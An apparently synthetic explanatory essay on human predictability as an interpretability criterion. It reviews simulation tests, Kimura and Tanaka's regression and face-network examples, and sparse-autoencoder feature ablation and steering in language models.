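# Human predictability of neural networks under perturbation as a criterion of interpretability

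## Neural networks, perturbations and what it is to predict a model

Interpretability research tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. The field has no agreed definition of interpretability, but under several definitions in use, a model is interpretable to the degree that a person can predict what it will do. In *New Perspective of Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kimura and Tanaka (2019) applied this idea to perturbations, which are deliberate changes to a model or its input. They used the term "human predictability" for how easily a person can predict the change in a network's inference when the model is perturbed.

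### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network is a long calculation on numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. It multiplies these inputs by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple function, and repeats this layer by layer to produce an output. During training, a program adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs mostly match the wanted answers. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the intermediate results, called activations, still vary with the input.

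A toy network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and a single activation, *h*, has all of these parts:

*h* = max(0, 2*a* − *b*)

score = 3*h* − 4

The answer is "yes" if the score is above 0 and "no" otherwise. The weights are 2, −1 and 3, and the −4 is a constant that training would also set. max(0, …) turns any negative sum into zero. Most people can follow this using only arithmetic. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues had online participants work through small networks of this type by hand. They described max(0, …) to participants as "the bigger number of 0 and" the running total.

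With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the sum 2*a* − *b* is 3, so *h* is 3, the score is 9 − 4 = 5, and the answer is yes. The table shows the results of three changes to that starting point.

| Change | *h* | Score | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 5 | yes |
| Input *b* goes from 1 to 3 | 1 | −1 | no |
| Weight 3 becomes 1 | 3 | −1 | no |
| Activation *h* becomes 2 | 2 | 2 | yes |

Raising *b* perturbs the input and leaves the network unchanged. Lowering the weight changes the network itself, which affects its answers on other inputs too. The original answers yes whenever 2*a* − *b* is above 4/3, and the altered one only when it is above 4. Setting *h* to 2 overwrites an intermediate result in one calculation and leaves the inputs and weights alone. Changes inside the network, to weights or activations, are called interventions. They can produce behaviour that no input would. Setting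 *h* to −1, for example, gives a score of −7, whereas no choice of *a* and *b* can bring the score below −4.

Even here, the effect of a change depends on the starting values. From *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, adding 1 to *b* lowers the score by 3. From *a* = 2 and *b* = 4, adding 1 to *b* changes nothing, because *h* is already zero. One such kink is easy to keep in mind, but a large language model has billions of weights and a great many kinks, and nobody can trace a change through it by hand.

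### What it means to simulate a model

Anyone who has followed the sums above has simulated the toy network in Lipton's sense. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* proposes that a person fully understands a model only if they can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton called this simulatability and treated it as transparency of the whole model. He distinguished it from decomposability, where each part of the model has an intuitive meaning (one node of a decision tree might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150), and from transparency of the training algorithm.

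The words "in reasonable time" matter because a person with enough patience and paper could run any network. Lipton conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thought human capacity so limited that the ambiguity might cover only several orders of magnitude. He also distinguished the size of a model from the computation needed for one prediction. A decision tree may have a huge number of nodes but need only a short walk from root to leaf to make a prediction. He concluded that, contrary to common opinion, a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

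Experimenters have since used "simulatable" more loosely. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, by any method. Simulatability is then a matter of degree, measured by how often a predictor (the person or program making the predictions) correctly states the output of the target model (the model under study).

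A network can be simulatable for someone in one sense but not the other. Suppose someone has seen a few dozen answers from the toy network and arrives at the rule "yes when twice *a* exceeds *b* by more than about 1.3". They will predict the answer correctly for practically every input without ever having heard of *h*. The network is then highly simulatable for them in Hase and Bansal's sense, although they have not stepped through any of its calculations. But they cannot use the rule to predict what happens if *h* becomes 2 or the weight 3 becomes 1. Being able to predict the effect of changed inputs is not enough, by itself, to predict the effect of interventions.

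### Forward and counterfactual simulation

The two standard tests come from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They wanted a way to measure interpretability, which the field had been in the habit of recognising on sight. They divided evaluations into three kinds. The first uses real users doing a real job, the second uses people doing a simplified task, and the third uses no people and takes a formal property, such as a model's sparsity, as a proxy for interpretability. The simulation tests are of the second kind.

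In forward simulation, a participant sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim added that the true answer is irrelevant, so if the model labels a photograph of a cat "dog", the correct prediction is "dog".

Counterfactual simulation has had two meanings. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, participants see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and say what must change for the model to give some other output. For the toy network, participants would be told that *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 give a yes, and asked how to get a no. Raising *b* to 3 or lowering *a* to 1 would work, as would many other changes. Hase and Bansal instead gave participants the edited input and had them predict the output, arguing that this scales better than collecting creative responses. For the toy network, participants would be told that *b* is now 3 and asked for the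 answer.

Some work still uses counterfactual simulation in its original sense. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024), for instance, participants must identify how a specific input needs to change. Recent experimental work, such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), tends to follow Hase and Bansal in using the term for a test in which the predictor knows the output for one input and must state the output for a changed version of it. This reversed task is easier to score, because there is one right answer, but it is also easier to guess. With two possible outputs, random guessing gets about half the questions right, while someone who has to propose a change has no short list of answers to choose from.

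### Predicting a result and understanding a cause

A year before Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper, *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) defined a method as interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Molnar's textbook, in its chapter *Interpretability*, gives a common paraphrase of this definition, the degree to which a human can "consistently predict the model's result". The paraphrase omits efficiency, and with it the idea, which Lipton shared, that a person should be able to make the prediction in a reasonable time.

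Kim and colleagues based an experiment directly on their definition, which shows how easily a definition of this type can be turned into a measurement. Participants saw an image and six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and had to assign the image to a group. The researchers timed them and counted correct answers. Kim and colleagues reported that participants were right 87.5% of the time when each group came with a selection of typical and atypical examples, and 56% of the time when they had the full set of images. These numbers are rough, because this was a pilot with only four participants, and results differed widely between them.

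Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, preferred Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. This definition does not include prediction. A person who relies on the memorised rule can predict the toy network's "no" for *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, but to give its cause, they would have to say something like "*b* was so large that *h* reached only 1, and three times 1 does not outweigh the 4".

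Miller's survey of philosophy and psychology also gives reasons to think the two ideas are related. He cites the psychologist Fritz Heider's view that people look for explanations to form a stable model they can use for prediction and control. He argues that people who ask why something happened nearly always want to know why it happened instead of something else. Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual task comes close to that question, since a participant who can say what would have changed a yes to a no has found a difference the output depends on. Hase and Bansal went further and took successful prediction as a sign that a person understands why a model produces its outputs, a step others dispute.

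Kim and colleagues' definition is attractive in practice because checking whether a prediction is right is simpler than judging how well someone understands a cause.

### What a test has to settle

Two experiments may both show that people can predict a model, yet measure quite different abilities. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know what the experimenter perturbed, what the predictor had to predict, who the predictor was, and what the predictor could see.

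A perturbation may change an input, an activation or a weight, and the size and selection of the changes also matter. If most changes in a test leave the output unchanged, a participant can do well by always answering "no change". Slack and colleagues altered one input value at a time and chose their cases so that the model's classification changed in exactly half of them, so a participant who always answered "no change" would be right only half the time.

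The predictor may have to state the new output, whether the output changes, or by how much. Some of these predictions are more demanding than others. In the toy network, when *h* goes from 3 to 2, the score drops from 5 to 2 but the answer remains yes. A person who wrongly believes that *h* has no influence would still correctly predict that the answer is yes and that it has not changed. Only a question about the score would reveal the mistake.

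Studies differ in who makes the predictions and what they already know. Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and trained their models on synthetic data, so that nobody could draw on knowledge of the subject matter. Hase and Bansal used 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations under test relied on conditional probabilities and similar concepts. Other researchers have a language model predict instead of a person. This is cheaper, but the resulting score is evidence about human predictability only to the extent that the language model predicts as people would.

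What the predictor can see probably makes the largest difference. Someone who has the toy network's formulas can calculate its output, while someone who has only a list of earlier inputs and answers must look for a pattern. Slack and colleagues showed participants the entire model and let them fill in the calculation for the first input. For the changed input, participants could still see their earlier working but had no blank fields for redoing the calculation. Some explanations also contain the answer. LIME, a widely used method that approximates a model near one input with a simple weighted sum, comes with a predicted probability for that input, so a participant who sees it needs little reasoning to predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal therefore used different inputs for the explained examples and the test questions in their forward test.

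### Rating a model and rating an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted their tests to work whether the explanation is the model itself or an account someone produces afterwards for a model nobody can read. This makes the tests widely applicable, but it also means researchers can use the same procedure to answer two separate questions.

Slack and colleagues compared how well people could predict decision trees, logistic regressions (weighted sums that a final formula turns into a probability) and small neural networks. Hase and Bansal used people's predictions to rate explanations rather than types of model. In their forward test, participants first studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations, and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. The explanation gain is their accuracy with explanations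 minus their accuracy without them.

People can predict a network well even when its explanation barely helps them. Suppose they predict its output correctly 90% of the time without an explanation and 91% of the time with one. For another network, the figures might be 55% and 75%. The second explanation is far more useful, although people still predict the second network less well than the first. If a paper reports only the accuracy people reached with explanations, 91% and 75%, a reader could easily conclude that the first explanation was better.

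## Kimura and Tanaka's definition of human predictability

Kimura and Tanaka set out to rate models, and their definition grew out of the practical problem that engineers improve deep neural networks (those with many layers) largely by trial and error. They wanted people to bring their own insight to this work, an approach known as human-in-the-loop machine learning. In one common form, people choose the training data. Kimura and Tanaka instead had in mind someone who changes a trained network while it is processing inputs. If that person knows beforehand what a change will do, they can choose one deliberately instead of trying many.

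They also observed that researchers usually have to compute how a model responds to a change. For example, a partial dependence plot shows how the model's average prediction changes as one feature varies. Permutation importance measures how much the model's error grows when researchers shuffle one feature's values. Kimura and Tanaka argued that researchers need these tools because people cannot foresee the model's response. If people could foresee it easily, the model would be highly interpretable.

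### Which changes count

In their abstract, Kimura and Tanaka define human predictability as "easiness to predict the change of the inference when perturbating the model". In the body of the paper, they argue for this definition by discussing perturbations of "the input or the feature" instead, without commenting on the change. "Feature" is also ambiguous, because in permutation importance it usually means an input variable, but they also use it for the activations inside their own network.

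Whether a network counts as interpretable can depend on whether the definition refers to perturbing the inputs or perturbing the model. Someone who knows the toy network only by a memorised rule about *a* and *b* can predict its behaviour very well when the inputs change, but not when the model itself does.

Kimura and Tanaka's examples mostly support the wording in the abstract. They change the coefficients of regression models, remove parts of a network and rescale its activations, all of which change the model rather than its input. They alter input images in one experiment, but only to test how robust an intervention is to noise.

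They are also inconsistent about what a person should be able to predict. When they argue for the definition, they refer to the "tendency" of the change, which suggests that predicting its direction is enough. The definition refers to the change itself. Later, they call a network human-predictable because "we can know in advance the accuracy change" that follows an intervention. Accuracy is calculated over thousands of inputs, so someone might predict it well without being able to predict the effect on any single one.

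### Complex models and easy operations

Kimura and Tanaka stress that a complex function can still meet their definition, as long as the result of an operation on it matches human intuition. For example, someone who turns up the bass on a stereo knows roughly what will happen to a song, even if they could never write out its waveform. In allowing complex functions, Kimura and Tanaka ask for much less than Lipton, who wanted a person to be able to step through the whole calculation.

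They also treat predictability as a property of a model paired with an operation on it. The toy network shows why. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, each reduction of 1 in the outer weight (the 3 in 3*h* − 4) lowers the score by 3, however far the weight is reduced. Raising *b* from 1 also lowers the score, but only until *b* reaches 4. The network is easier to predict under changes to the outer weight than under changes to *b*, so a single rating would be misleading.

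Some operations are easy to predict for almost any network. If the last step adds a constant, as it does in the toy network, then raising the constant from −4 to 1 raises the score by 5 for every input, even in a network with billions of weights. Finding one predictable operation is therefore no evidence that people understand the rest of a network. Kimura and Tanaka gave no rule for which operations should count, but the two they chose for their own network are useful, because one makes the network smaller and the other makes it more robust to noise.

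### Ranking three regressions

Before turning to networks, Kimura and Tanaka illustrated the definition with regression, in which someone fits a curve to data by choosing coefficients. They compared three ways of writing the curve, for *x* between −1 and 1:

- An ordinary polynomial adds up powers of *x*, each multiplied by a coefficient.
- A Legendre series does the same with the Legendre polynomials *P*₀, *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on. For example, *P*₀ = 1, *P*₂ = (3*x*² − 1)/2 and *P*₄ = (35*x*⁴ − 30*x*² + 3)/8.
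- A Fourier series adds up waves, cos π*nx* and sin π*nx*, where a larger *n* gives a faster wave.

Each model has 2*N* + 1 coefficients, so the models are equal in size. Kimura and Tanaka ranked the Fourier series highest in human predictability, the Legendre series second and the ordinary polynomial last. They ranked the ordinary polynomial last because its terms are not orthogonal. Two curves are orthogonal if their product averages to zero over the interval, as it does for any two different terms of the Legendre or the Fourier series. According to Kimura and Tanaka, changing a coefficient in the ordinary polynomial affects the other terms, but changing one in an orthogonal series does not.

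Taken literally, this is wrong about the ordinary polynomial. All three models are linear in their coefficients, meaning that each model is a sum of fixed curves, each multiplied by its own coefficient. Raising a coefficient by 1 adds exactly one copy of its curve, whatever the other coefficients are. The table shows how much this adds at three values of *x*, and on average, for one term from each model.

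| Coefficient raised by 1 | At *x* = 0 | At *x* = 0.5 | At *x* = 1 | Average from −1 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *x*⁴ | 0 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.2 |
| *P*₄ | 0.375 | −0.29 | 1 | 0 |
| cos 2π*x* | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If the task is to sketch what one change will add, the ordinary polynomial does not look like the hardest of the three. Most people would probably find *x*⁴, a U with a flat bottom, easier to draw than *P*₄, which has a bump in the middle, dips below zero on either side and then climbs steeply at both ends.

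The ordinary polynomial and the Legendre series can express the same curves, since both cover every polynomial up to degree 2*N*. Fitting both to the same data by least squares, with enough data points, gives the same curve, so moving *x* from 0.2 to 0.3 has the same effect on both. The ranking of these two models therefore makes sense only for changes to the coefficients. Human predictability in this sense depends on how a function is written as well as on what the function is.

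### Where orthogonality helps

Orthogonality does make some consequences of a change easier to foresee, including its effect on the average height of the curve. In terms of Legendre polynomials,

*x*⁴ = (1/5)*P*₀ + (4/7)*P*₂ + (8/35)*P*₄

*P*₀ is a constant and every other Legendre polynomial averages to zero, so only the coefficient of *P*₀ affects the average of a curve written as a Legendre series. When the curve is written as an ordinary polynomial, the coefficient of every even power affects the average. For example, raising the coefficient of *x*⁴ by 1 raises the average by 1/5 and also adds some *P*₂. A person who changes one even-power coefficient therefore has to adjust at least one other to keep the average the same.

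Translating in the other direction also mixes terms, because *P*₄ is a mixture of *x*⁴, *x*² and a constant, so mixing alone does not count against the ordinary polynomial. However, the average is the same quantity in either notation, and a person may well care about it.

Changing two coefficients together brings out a larger difference. One way to measure the overall size of a change is to square the difference between the old curve and the new one and integrate it from −1 to 1. Raising the coefficient of *x*² by 1 gives a squared change of 2/5, or 0.4, and raising that of *x*⁴ by 1 gives 2/9, or about 0.222. *P*₂ and *P*₄ give exactly the same two figures, so the two models look alike as long as a person changes one coefficient at a time. When both coefficients change by 1, the results are

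∫(*x*² ± *x*⁴)² d*x* = 2/5 ± 4/7 + 2/9

∫(*P*₂ ± *P*₄)² d*x* = 2/5 + 2/9

For the ordinary polynomial, the squared change is 1.194 if both coefficients move in the same direction and 0.051 if they move in opposite directions. For the Legendre series, it is 0.622 either way. The difference arises because *x*² and *x*⁴ are similar curves, and their overlap adds 4/7 to the squared change or subtracts 4/7 from it. *P*₂ and *P*₄ have no overlap, so a person who knows the size of each separate change can add the two. Doing the same for the ordinary polynomial would also give 0.622, which is too low by a factor of about two when the coefficients move in the same direction and too high by a factor of about twelve when they move in opposite directions.

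This advantage applies only to the overall size of a combined change, because at any particular *x*, two changes add up in all three models. The exact figures also assume that every value of *x* between −1 and 1 matters equally. If the data cluster in one part of the interval, Legendre polynomials overlap there too. Later work on interventions deals with almost orthogonal features, whose overlap is small but not zero.

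Kimura and Tanaka describe changing a coefficient without refitting the curve, but their remark about other terms would be correct if someone refitted it after each change. Suppose the data follow *x*⁴ exactly, and someone deletes the highest term and refits the remaining ones. In the ordinary polynomial, the constant changes from 0 to −3/35 and the coefficient of *x*² from 0 to 6/7, while in the Legendre series the coefficients of *P*₀ and *P*₂ stay at 1/5 and 4/7.

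### Whether waves are easier to imagine

None of this distinguishes the Fourier series from the Legendre series, because both are orthogonal. Kimura and Tanaka put the Fourier series first because, they claimed, people find a wave of a given frequency easy to imagine and a Legendre polynomial difficult. They offered no evidence for this claim.

Psychologists have tested how well people predict curves of different shapes, though not in quite the way the claim requires. León Villagrá, Preda and Lucas (2018), in *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation*, recruited 322 people online and assigned each a straight line, a parabola or a wave. Participants estimated 40 points with feedback and then 40 more, further along the curve, without it. Without feedback, the average error was 0.11 for the line, 0.14 for the parabola and 0.24 for the wave, whose values ranged only from 0.2 to 0.8. The wave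 was hardest whether participants could see all the earlier points or had to remember them, but many who could see the points continued the wave as a wave.

This weakens the idea that waves are easy in general, but it does not refute Kimura and Tanaka. Participants had to discover the curve from points, whereas someone who changes a Fourier coefficient already knows which wave they are adding. The study also compared waves with a plain parabola, which is far easier to picture than a high-degree Legendre polynomial.

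Some evidence also favours waves. Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues note in *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions* (2016) that people appear to prefer linear and periodic functions. In one experiment, 50 people rated how well they could predict 40 functions. They gave higher ratings to functions built from a few simple patterns, such as a line plus a wave, than to functions drawn from a blend of frequency bands. A familiar wave may therefore stop helping people predict a function once it is combined with many others. With a Fourier series, people might easily picture the wave they are adding but struggle to picture the resulting curve.

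### A network that recognises facial attributes

Kimura and Tanaka's main example is a convolutional neural network, which scans an image with small filters. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations that records where in the image the filter responded. Their network uses four layers of filters to turn a photograph of a face into 128 channels. It then answers 40 yes-or-no questions about the photograph, such as whether the person is smiling or wearing a hat. The photographs and labels come from CelebA, a public set of 202,599 images, with 182,637 for training and 19,962 for testing.

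Each of the 40 attributes has its own classifier, and each classifier has its own attention mask. A mask is a set of multipliers that lets some activations through and dims others. For attribute *k*, the network calculates

answer for *k* = classifier *k* (mask *k* × activations)

where the multiplication goes element by element. Many earlier methods produced one mask for all the channels together. Here the mask has a separate layer for each of the 128 channels, so a person can look up which channel matters for which attribute and in which part of the image. A small penalty during training pushes the mask values towards zero, so that only the important ones stay large. Kimura and Tanaka argued that this transparency makes the effects of interventions predictable.

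The masks often look sensible. They concentrate on the mouth for "mouth slightly open" and cover a wider area, including the eyes, for "smiling". The written account of individual channels is less reliable. Kimura and Tanaka list channel 50 among those the network uses for smiling but not for an open mouth, and in the next sentence among those it uses for both, so their account would not help a person predict the effect of removing it.

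They also compared the masks of different attributes and found that the mask for "black hair" is most similar to the one for "blond hair", followed by "brown hair", "bald", "wearing hat" and "gray hair". All of these plausibly depend on the same region of the image. But black and blond hair rarely go together, so a channel that raises the score for one may well lower it for the other. Someone who knows only that two attributes share a channel can guess that removing it will affect both, but not in which direction.

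Most of this analysis is older than the definition. Kimura and Tanaka's *Interpretation of Feature Space using Multi-Channel Attentional Sub-Networks* (April 2019) contains the same masks and the same remarks about channel 50. It also lists pairs of channels with correlations as high as 0.98 and mentions network pruning as a possible application. The average accuracy printed there, 92.05%, does not match the 40 figures above it, which average 90.17%. For the September paper, Kimura and Tanaka simplified the network and compared it with six others, and the seven accuracies range from 81.13% to 91.07%. They acknowledged that their network was not the most accurate, but considered it good enough for discussing interpretability.

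### Removing channels

The first operation they tested is semantic channel pruning, which removes channels that duplicate one another. It has three steps:

1. Train the network and then keep its weights fixed.
2. Run the training images through it and calculate how strongly each pair of channels correlates.
3. Go through the highly correlated pairs and remove one channel from each.

Kimura and Tanaka reason that a network does not need several channels with the same role. To choose which of two such channels to remove, they compare the L1-norms of the channels' weights, which are the sums of the weights' absolute values. They write that they remove the channel with the lower norm when they introduce the method, but the one with the higher norm when they describe the experiment.

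These instructions can have quite different effects. Suppose two channels always rise and fall together, but one contributes twice as much as the other to an attribute's score. Removing the weaker channel takes away a third of their combined contribution, while removing the stronger one takes away two thirds. The reasoning also has a weakness, because high correlation alone does not let a person predict that the answers will stay the same. Even if the channels are perfect duplicates, removing one lowers the score unless someone retrains the network or scales up the other channel to compensate.

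Kimura and Tanaka removed increasing numbers of channels and measured accuracy, comparing their method with random removal. They reported that random removal reduced accuracy linearly and that their own method selected "more meaningful channels". This is evidence that correlations are a useful guide to pruning, but it does not establish that the pruned network was easier to predict. The linear decline under random removal was itself fairly easy to predict, because anyone who has seen the first half of a straight line can estimate the rest, and a straight line was the easiest shape to continue in León Villagrá and colleagues' experiment.

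### Adjusting the masks

The other operation changes the values in the attention masks without retraining. Kimura and Tanaka compare it to the tone curve in photo-editing software, which brightens the light parts of a picture and darkens the dark parts. The formula has two settings, *n* and β. For a mask value *M* between 0 and 1,

*g* = (1 + β)*h* − β

where *h* = (2*M*)ⁿ/2 if *M* is below 0.5, and *h* = 1 − (2 − 2*M*)ⁿ/2 otherwise. With *n* = 1 and β = 0, nothing changes. With *n* = 2 and β = 0, a mask value of 0.2 becomes 0.08 and a value of 0.8 becomes 0.92, so weak areas get weaker and strong areas stronger. Raising β to 0.5 turns these into −0.38 and 0.88.

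The September version, as printed, multiplies the activation by *g*, so a value of −0.38 reverses the activation's sign. Kimura and Tanaka's *Intentional Attention Mask Transformation for Robust CNN Classification* (May 2019) uses the same formula but multiplies by 1 + *g*, which here is 0.62 and reduces the activation. Someone who expected β to suppress unimportant areas would therefore predict the May network's behavior correctly, but not the September network's.

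To test the operation, Kimura and Tanaka added random noise to the images, with a standard deviation from 0 to 0.5, and plotted accuracy for several combinations of *n* and β. Adjusting these settings reduced the loss of accuracy caused by noise. They had already reported this experiment in May, in nearly the same words, as a test of robustness. In September they presented it as an example of human predictability, arguing that people can know the change in accuracy in advance. But nobody wrote down a forecast beforehand, so the measured changes can't be compared with predictions.

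### What is missing from the evidence

Kimura and Tanaka judged for themselves which models people would find easy to predict. They did not ask anyone to make predictions in either the regression examples or the experiments, and their reasoning about the ordinary polynomial fails for a single change.

Their measurements also concern accuracy, which can hide most of the changes a person would need to predict. If an intervention makes the network get 50 photographs wrong that it used to get right, and 50 right that it used to get wrong, its accuracy stays the same even though 100 answers have changed. A person who predicted "no change" would be correct about the accuracy without having foreseen any of those 100 changes.

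Finally, "easiness" has no unit, so we can't say how much more predictable one model is than another. Researchers could use people's ratings as a scale. In *Assessing the Perceived Predictability of Functions*, Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2015) had 47 people look at points from 50 functions and rate from 0 to 100 how well they could predict a new point. Smoother functions got higher ratings (an average correlation of 0.36) and noisier ones got lower ratings (−0.24). The number of points shown made almost no difference (0.06), although more data generally makes a function easier to predict. Schulz and colleagues suggested that people may be overconfident when they see only a few points. Ratings therefore measure how predictable something seems, and people's prediction errors are a better guide to how predictable it is. The time people take would also be a useful measure, since a prediction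 that requires an hour of calculation isn't easy.

A year after the definition appeared, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reported experiments on how well people can predict activations in convolutional networks, a different task from predicting how outputs change after an intervention. A direct test on the face network would be simple. Researchers could show people a photograph and the attention masks, tell them that channel 14 is about to be switched off, and ask which of the 40 answers will change. A second group could do the same without seeing the masks. If the first group did no better, the masks would not be making the network predictable, even if they look sensible.

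## Predicting the effect of a change inside the network

Predicting what will happen when part of a network is switched off is harder with a language model than with the face network, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A person told that unit 2,051 will be set to zero has little to base a prediction on. Researchers therefore look first for features, directions in the activations that seem to stand for something nameable, such as coffee or a first name. They can then change one feature and check whether a person could have predicted the effect from its name.

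### Finding a feature and changing it

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of the target model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used autoencoders with up to 262,000 features. An encoder turns the activations at one point in the model into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the original activations from that list. If *x* is the list of activations,

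*z* = sparse(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *c*

where sparse(…) sets all but a few entries to zero. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* so that the rebuilt *x̂* is close to *x*. Each column of *D* is then the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of *z* is the strength of that feature at that moment. In Paulo and colleagues' autoencoders, fewer than 60 features were active at a time.

Training produces directions but doesn't label them. To label a feature, Paulo and colleagues gave a language model 40 short passages in which the feature was active, with the relevant words marked, and asked it to describe what the passages had in common. Labels that people wrote for 100 features scored about as well as the model's on most measures.

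Researchers commonly intervene on a feature in one of two ways. Ablation switches it off by setting its entry in *z* to zero, which does nothing if the feature was already inactive. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, usually whether or not the feature was active. Because *x̂* never matches *x* exactly, researchers often add the difference back afterwards so that the autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't itself change the output.

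### Recognising an effect from its label

The labels above describe the text in which a feature is active, which may not be what the feature does to the output. Paulo and colleagues found one feature that made the target model produce words about reputation, although the passages that activated it had no simple description. They therefore wrote a second type of label, based on effects, and devised intervention scoring to rate it. For each feature, the procedure is as follows:

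1. Collect 40 passages that activate the feature, and cut each one off at the first word where it does so.
2. Use 10 of them to write the label. A language model receives the passages and a list of the next words that became more likely when the researchers strengthened the feature. It replies with a short summary, such as "numbers".
3. Have the target model continue each of the other 30 passages twice, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. Each continuation is at most eight tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).
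4. Give each continuation to another language model, the scorer, and record how probable it considers the label as a description of what the text contains in unusual amounts.

The score is the average difference in log probability:

*S* = average of [log *p*(label | altered text) − log *p*(label | ordinary text)]

If the label "numbers" has a probability of 0.01 after the ordinary text and 0.04 after the altered text, that pair contributes log 4, or about 1.39.

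The scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, works backwards compared with a person who has to foresee an intervention. It receives the result and assesses the label, whereas the person would receive the label and have to predict the result. Bayes' theorem connects the two tasks. If the scorer's probabilities were fully consistent, each difference would equal

[log *p*(altered | label) − log *p*(altered)] − [log *p*(ordinary | label) − log *p*(ordinary)]

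The first bracket is how much the label helps predict the altered text, and the second is the same for the ordinary text. The score therefore resembles an explanation gain. But language models' probabilities may not be consistent in this way, and recognising that a text contains many numbers is easier than predicting which numbers will appear.

A strong enough intervention could make the target model produce the same few words every time, which would be easy to label but not very informative. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared interventions of equal strength, measured by how far each one shifted the model's probabilities for the next token.

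They also ran two comparisons to check that the scores were meaningful. The first replaced the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialised one, whose directions are not expected to represent anything. These random features would score just as well if pushing the model in any direction produced describable text. The second kept the real features but shuffled their labels, which would make no difference if the labels were vague enough to fit any feature. The real features with their own labels scored higher than both, especially under stronger interventions. Scores were also higher in later layers, probably because these are closer to the output, but random features scored poorly even there.

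Paulo and colleagues compared intervention scores with a score called fuzzing, which tests whether a language model can use a feature's label to tell if someone has marked the right words in a passage. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the two scores had a slight negative correlation, so features whose activity was hard to describe tended to have effects that were somewhat easier to describe. A low fuzzing score is therefore a poor reason to conclude that nobody could predict a feature's effects. The result does not mean that a good activity label is a bad guide to effects, because each feature had separate labels for its activity and its effects. The correlation was also weak or absent in some other layers.

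The evidence about people is indirect. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well labels matched passages, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores. This supports using a language model instead of a person to judge when a feature is active, but judging the effects of an intervention is a different task.

### Whether the labelled content appears

Most published labels describe when a feature is active. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested whether labels also predict what happens when someone strengthens the feature. They used four language models, the largest with eight billion parameters. They chose ten simple topics, including coffee, snow, chess and San Francisco, and wrote 210 open-ended prompts that could plausibly lead to any of them, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". They effectively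 treated each label as a prediction, strengthening the feature labelled with a topic and checking whether that topic appeared in the next 30 tokens.

They set the feature to a multiple of the largest entry in *z*, so that any multiple above 1 made it the strongest feature present. To compare different methods, they measured the size of each edit relative to the original activations:

edit size = ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ / ‖*x*‖

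where *x*′ is the edited list of activations and ‖…‖ is the length of a list treated as an arrow. An edit size of 0.5 moves the activations by half their own length.

As edits grew, the labelled topic appeared more often until the success rate levelled off. Sparse autoencoders needed much larger edits than the logit lens, a simpler method that uses the target model's own final step to give every word in the vocabulary a direction. Bhalla and colleagues attributed this mainly to inaccurate labels. For example, a feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes turned out to encode beans and coffee beans, so strengthening it only sometimes produced the word "coffee". Because text about coffee beans is also about coffee, such a label can fit nearly all the passages it was based on and still lead a person to the wrong prediction.

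The effect also depends on the strength of the edit. A moderate edit to an autoencoder's yoga feature led Gemma 2 2B to write about doing a yoga class in a tree in Costa Rica. A larger edit led it to mention a yoga practice sequence and then repeat "that is a sequence" until it ran out of space. Someone who knew only the feature's label would have predicted more text about yoga, not this repetition. Edits made with the logit lens and its refinement, the tuned lens, produced the intended topic in roughly 50% and 60% of cases while keeping the text about as coherent as normal. Someone who always predicted the topic would appear would have been wrong about half the time, even with the best methods and topics chosen to be easy.

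Bhalla and colleagues also tried to steer models towards harder concepts (religious references, gendered language and French), but no feature-based method worked consistently. One altered output included the claim that "the piano is actually a Christian Muslim". This output would pass a check for religious words, although few people would have predicted it.

Two features with the same label can also be different interventions. For the same topics, directions from sparse autoencoders were nearly at right angles to those from the logit lens, even when both produced the labelled word. Bhalla and colleagues suspected that autoencoder features mostly represent what the text has already mentioned, while logit-lens directions represent what comes next. That explanation would fit Paulo and colleagues' finding that a feature's activity and its effects can need different descriptions.

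### When one change disturbs other features

Even a correct label for a feature describes only the intended effect of changing it. A sparse autoencoder has many more features than the target model has activations at that point, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. Changing one feature therefore shifts others, just as changing one coefficient of a polynomial can affect several of its properties.

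With two activations and three features, the best arrangement spreads the three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions is their dot product, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −0.5 here. If each feature is measured by its dot product with the activations, raising the first feature by 4 lowers the other two by 2 each.

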